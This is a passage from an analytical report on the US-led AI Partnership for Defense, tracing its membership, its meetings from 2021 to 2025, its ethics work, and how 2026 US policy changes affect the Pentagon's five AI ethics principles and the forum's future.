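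American experts were generally more favourable. Scharre, who also worked at CNAS, told Harper that the US military was "far ahead of other countries in thinking through these challenges" and deserved a lot of credit. He was praising the Pentagon's thinking about AI ethics, which is little evidence of whether the partnership would work. Rasser and Lamberth were his colleagues at CNAS, which had recommended international research on AI in December 2019, so its staff's support for the idea is unsurprising.

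Some concerns from outside the United States were about how membership might affect the invited countries. Canada's foreign minister had received a mandate in 2019 to support international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. The JAIC's forum left discussion of those weapons to the United Nations, but Marijan expected the forum to influence what members said there, and thought Canada could face more pressure to align with its partners.

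## What became of the founding aims, 2021 to 2026

The partnership's founders had four aims that outsiders can check: more members, about three meetings a year, ethics put into practice, and shared data and tools. Membership grew within eight months and then stopped growing. Meetings became less frequent after 2021, and there is no public sign that members ever pooled data through the forum. Progress on ethics is harder to judge, partly because American policy changed direction in 2026.

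### Members and meetings

In January 2021 the JAIC's spokesman, Arlo Abrahamson, said the founding partners would discuss "how and when other states could join" (Nextgov, *Pentagon’s AI Center Steers International Forum to Advance Military Tech Cooperation*), so existing members had some say over enlargement. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined that May, bringing the partnership from 13 countries to 16 (JAIC, *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense*, 2021). Trabucco had been worried by the absence of Germany and the Netherlands.

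No new members seem to have joined since. The CDAO (2025), the JAIC's successor, still counted 16 members in June 2025. But officials may speak more openly in a small, stable group. After the tenth meeting, the office credited the "confidential setting" with encouraging candid discussion.

| Meeting | Date | Host | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | January 2021 | JAIC | Data readiness |
| 3 | 26–27 May 2021 | JAIC | Recruiting and training staff |
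| 4 | 20–21 October 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence | Governance |
| 5 | 2–3 March 2022 | Canada | Partnerships with industry and universities |
| 6 | Between March 2022 and June 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7 | 7–8 June 2023 | CDAO and Norway | High-quality data |
| 8 | Between June 2023 and April 2024 | Unknown | Possibly command and control |
| 9 | 10–11 April 2024 | CDAO | Procurement and partnerships |
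| 10 | 28 October 2024 | CDAO, in Reston, Virginia | Putting responsible AI into practice |
| 11 | 25 June 2025 | CDAO | Use cases |

No public notice of the sixth or eighth meeting seems to exist, and both are known only from the numbering of later meetings. The CDAO added "command and control" to its list of the forum's topics between June 2023 and April 2024, so the eighth meeting may have covered it.

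The partnership kept to its schedule in 2021 and then averaged about two meetings a year. It had reached its eleventh meeting by June 2025, when three a year would have brought it to its fifteenth. The slowdown coincided with the end of the JAIC. Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021) describes a memo that made the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the JAIC's "successor organization". The merger took effect in 2022, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability* reports that the JAIC then stopped operating independently. The CDAO also absorbed the Pentagon's chief data officer and its in-house software team, so the partnership made up a smaller share of the new office's work than it had of the JAIC's.

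There appears to be no public notice of a twelfth meeting as of early December 2026, more than 17 months after the eleventh. No earlier gap was that long, since even the fifth and seventh meetings were only 15 months apart. This is weak evidence that the meetings have stopped, because the sixth and eighth received little publicity and a partner ministry could have hosted another quietly. But the CDAO publicised each of the last three meetings.

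Britain, Canada and Norway took turns hosting between 2021 and 2023, which made the forum less dependent on one American office. But the CDAO alone ran the last three known meetings, and it is not clear who would call the next one if the United States loses interest.

### Ethics in practice

Ethics was the main subject of the first meeting but was not the theme of another known meeting for four years. The topics in between were still relevant to ethics, because Esper had wanted ethical principles throughout the AI delivery pipeline. At the second meeting, delegates discussed the state of their data, as well as safety and responsible use across a product's life. The third meeting was about staff, and the fourth covered standards, regulation and risk management, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. A ministry needs all of this before it can check, for example, a model that flags trucks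 in drone footage, because someone has to keep the records, know how to read them and have the authority to reject the model.

The members were not working towards a common standard. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who led the JAIC after Jack Shanahan, said that hearing how other countries governed AI was useful for improving "our own unique solution" (JAIC, *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue*).

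Later meetings paid more attention to suppliers. The JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022) describes sessions on working with companies and universities and on protecting AI technology. The ninth meeting covered procurement. This is one of the few points where a ministry can make ethics binding, by writing tests or record-keeping duties into a contract. But the CDAO's account of the meeting (2024) emphasised access to talent and "cutting-edge technologies" and did not mention such clauses.

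Responsible AI became the main theme again in October 2024, when members met in person for the first time. The CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) describes panels and table-top exercises on how to implement it. It doesn't give the scenarios or name anything a member changed as a result. The 2025 meeting moved on to examples of AI in use, including autonomy in military missions and how to turn prototypes into working systems. Douglas Matty, then head of the CDAO, told members that the question was "how quickly, responsibly, collaboratively, and strategically" they would adopt AI.

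The clearest progress was inside the Pentagon. On 26 May 2021, the day the third meeting opened, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the Department of Defense's commitment to the five principles in a memo that presented ethical leadership as a way to "strengthen partnerships around the world". A detailed implementation plan followed in June 2022. As late as December 2025, the CDAO still promised on its *Responsible AI* page that the Department would develop and deploy only AI that was consistent with the principles. The Department had its own reasons for this work and would probably have done it without the partnership.

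### A shared toolkit, but no shared data

The best candidate for a shared tool is the Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist that the Department published in November 2023. It takes programme managers through the laws, ethical questions and good practices that apply to an AI project. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, says his team developed a second version with NATO, matching the American checklist to NATO's principles and its description of the stages in an AI system's life.

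Johnson hoped that allies with similar approval processes would eventually accept each other's certificates, though in October 2024 this was still a long-term ambition. For example, if the French ministry had tested a model that flags trucks, and its tests and records met American requirements, the Department could connect the model to an American network without repeating all the work. This would be a practical answer to Alka Patel's question at the first meeting about how countries with different principles could still operate together.

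The partnership probably deserves little credit for the toolkit. Johnson described it as his team's work with NATO. NATO is not a member of the partnership, and five of the partnership's 16 countries (Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) are outside the alliance. He mentioned work with "other allies and partners" but gave no details. He spoke at the conference that included the partnership's tenth meeting, so its members at least had a chance to learn about the toolkit. The NATO version is not public, so it is hard to tell how much the allies changed.

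There is no published arrangement for sharing data through the partnership. The seventh meeting would have been a natural place to announce one, since Norway's defence minister helped to open it and experts compared ways of labelling data, checking its quality and linking separate stores. The CDAO described these as approaches and lessons, and did not mention any exchange of data. Such discussions could still help, because Lin-Greenberg had identified inconsistent labels in 2020 as one of the obstacles to a joint model.

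Denmark, a founding member, has now gone further with Ukraine, which is outside the partnership. On 18 November 2026 the two countries signed a letter of intent on AI and data. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026), Denmark is joining a Ukrainian platform called Avengers Labs to train models on five million frames of battlefield imagery. The two countries also plan to develop AI systems together. The letter is only a beginning, but this is very close to what Mark Beall had hoped the partnership would do. Ukraine has more reason to share than most of the partnership's members because it has fresh combat data and urgently needs foreign help. Two governments also have fewer laws and secrets to work around than sixteen do.

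### New priorities in Washington

By then the American approach had changed. In August 2025, seven weeks after the eleventh meeting, the Deputy Secretary of Defense moved the CDAO under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, which the CDAO (2025) said would speed up the Department's use of AI. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025. Under the strategy, the Department aims to become an "AI-first" force and to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth tells officials in the strategy that moving too slowly is a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment".

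Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy omits the ethical use of AI and calls the Department's principles "conspicuously absent". The strategy's passage on "Responsible AI" uses the term to mean models without ideological "tuning" and without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. That definition doesn't settle who answers for a mistaken flag or how engineers should look for one. Defense One also notes that the previous administration's 2023 strategy had promoted rapid adoption, and Esper had put speed before ethics in his 2020 statement. The wish to move fast therefore predates the new strategy, but the omission of the ethical commitments is new.

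Hegseth mentions allies in one sentence, promising to use their "access, capabilities, investments, and insights" for shared objectives. He also lists two decades of operational data among America's main advantages and says no other military can replicate it. This view gives the department less reason to pool its data, even with allies.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the defence and intelligence agencies. It replaced NSM-25, which President Biden had issued days before the partnership's 2024 meeting. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. This fairly describes the priorities, although NSPM-11 also requires testing and makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties.

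Trump mentions allies only once in the memorandum's instructions, when he asks the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for engaging them and for sharing American findings about threatening foreign AI. He does not ask the Department of Defense to compare practices with other ministries. He orders exchanges of data and models, but only for use within the American national security agencies.

### Whether the five principles still stand

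No public order rescinds the five principles, so they formally remain in force. NSPM-11 cancels NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but that phrase probably does not cover the principles, which date from Trump's first term and are more than four years older than NSM-25. In June 2026 a Department website still linked to Lopez's report of the principles' adoption, although an old news item is weak evidence of current policy.

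It is unclear how much practical force the principles have. Hegseth's strategy orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, and NSPM-11 orders a similar revision. The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute. Since the principles are only department policy, the board could presumably waive the reviews and paperwork that put them into effect without changing the principles themselves.

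Hegseth has been openly hostile to the principle that military AI should be equitable. techdatorom's *Hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military AI development* (2026), an article on an obscure website, quotes him as saying "Gone are the days of equitable AI" and associating the idea with diversity programmes. The principle was narrower than that. It concerned errors such as a model mistaking farmers for fighters because its training footage was unbalanced, which is a military problem regardless of one's view of diversity programmes.

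NSPM-11 requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and its robustness requirement is stricter than the 2020 text. *Reliable* means much the same in both, that the system performs as required under given conditions. *Robust* means that it maintains its performance even outside the conditions it was meant for. A model built for desert footage would have to cope to some degree with a snowy forest, whereas the 2020 text only required engineers to define the model's proper use and test it for that. The Defense Innovation Board had asked for robustness in 2019, but the Department had dropped the word.

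*Controllable* resembles the governable principle. It requires that people can monitor a system and take "corrective action", but does not specify that they can switch it off. *Steerable* means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue chosen objectives, and has no counterpart among the five principles.

The other 2020 principles have weaker equivalents in NSPM-11. The memorandum forbids "ideological bias" but does not address accidental bias, which concerned the Board. It orders training on AI's limitations, which covers part of the traceable principle, but does not require auditable data sources and methods. Its language on accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, while the responsible principle covers the development, deployment and use of all the Department's AI. Some of what is missing may appear in the governance policy and classified annex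 that Trump ordered to be produced within 90 days. He also ordered the directive on autonomous weapons to be updated by early September, but it is unclear whether the Department has done so.

These differences matter to allies deciding whether to trust an American model that flags targets. NSPM-11 gives them some assurance that the model should work well and follow instructions, but less assurance that anyone can show them where its data came from.

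Some senators want to make the principles harder to change. Adam Schiff's Senate bill of 8 June 2026, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". The Department would have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. The January 2025 date falls just before Trump's second term, which suggests Schiff was worried about an unannounced rewrite.

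A broader proposal advanced further that month. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. Systems would need human supervision, a means of stopping them, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would put much of the content of the five principles into law, though not word for word, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed cutting by two-thirds, would have to check that systems are robust against enemies who adapt.

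### The partnership at the end of 2026

On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The new name does not refer to any technical milestone. According to the announcement, summarised in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), "defense partnerships" will continue "uninterrupted". That could include the AI Partnership for Defense, but the announcement does not name it, and the phrase could equally refer to work with companies.

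It is also hard to tell who runs the forum. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website lists only two officials: Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and Andy Mapes, the principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople did not provide an updated description of the office's structure. In 2020, by contrast, the JAIC put Beall, Culberson and Patel forward by name to explain the partnership.

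Several members are meanwhile building alternatives. In November 2026 France, Germany and Sweden joined with Italy and Poland, which are not in the partnership, to set up an international centre for defence AI. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026) lists sharing best practices, the partnership's main activity, among the centre's purposes. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), published the same day by ICDS, a think tank in Estonia, another founding member, argues that European allies need to be able to use AI in defence, including advanced models, without the United States. France had worried about dependence on American technology since at least 2019. These countries could still attend a twelfth meeting of the partnership, but they have less need for the United States to arrange one.
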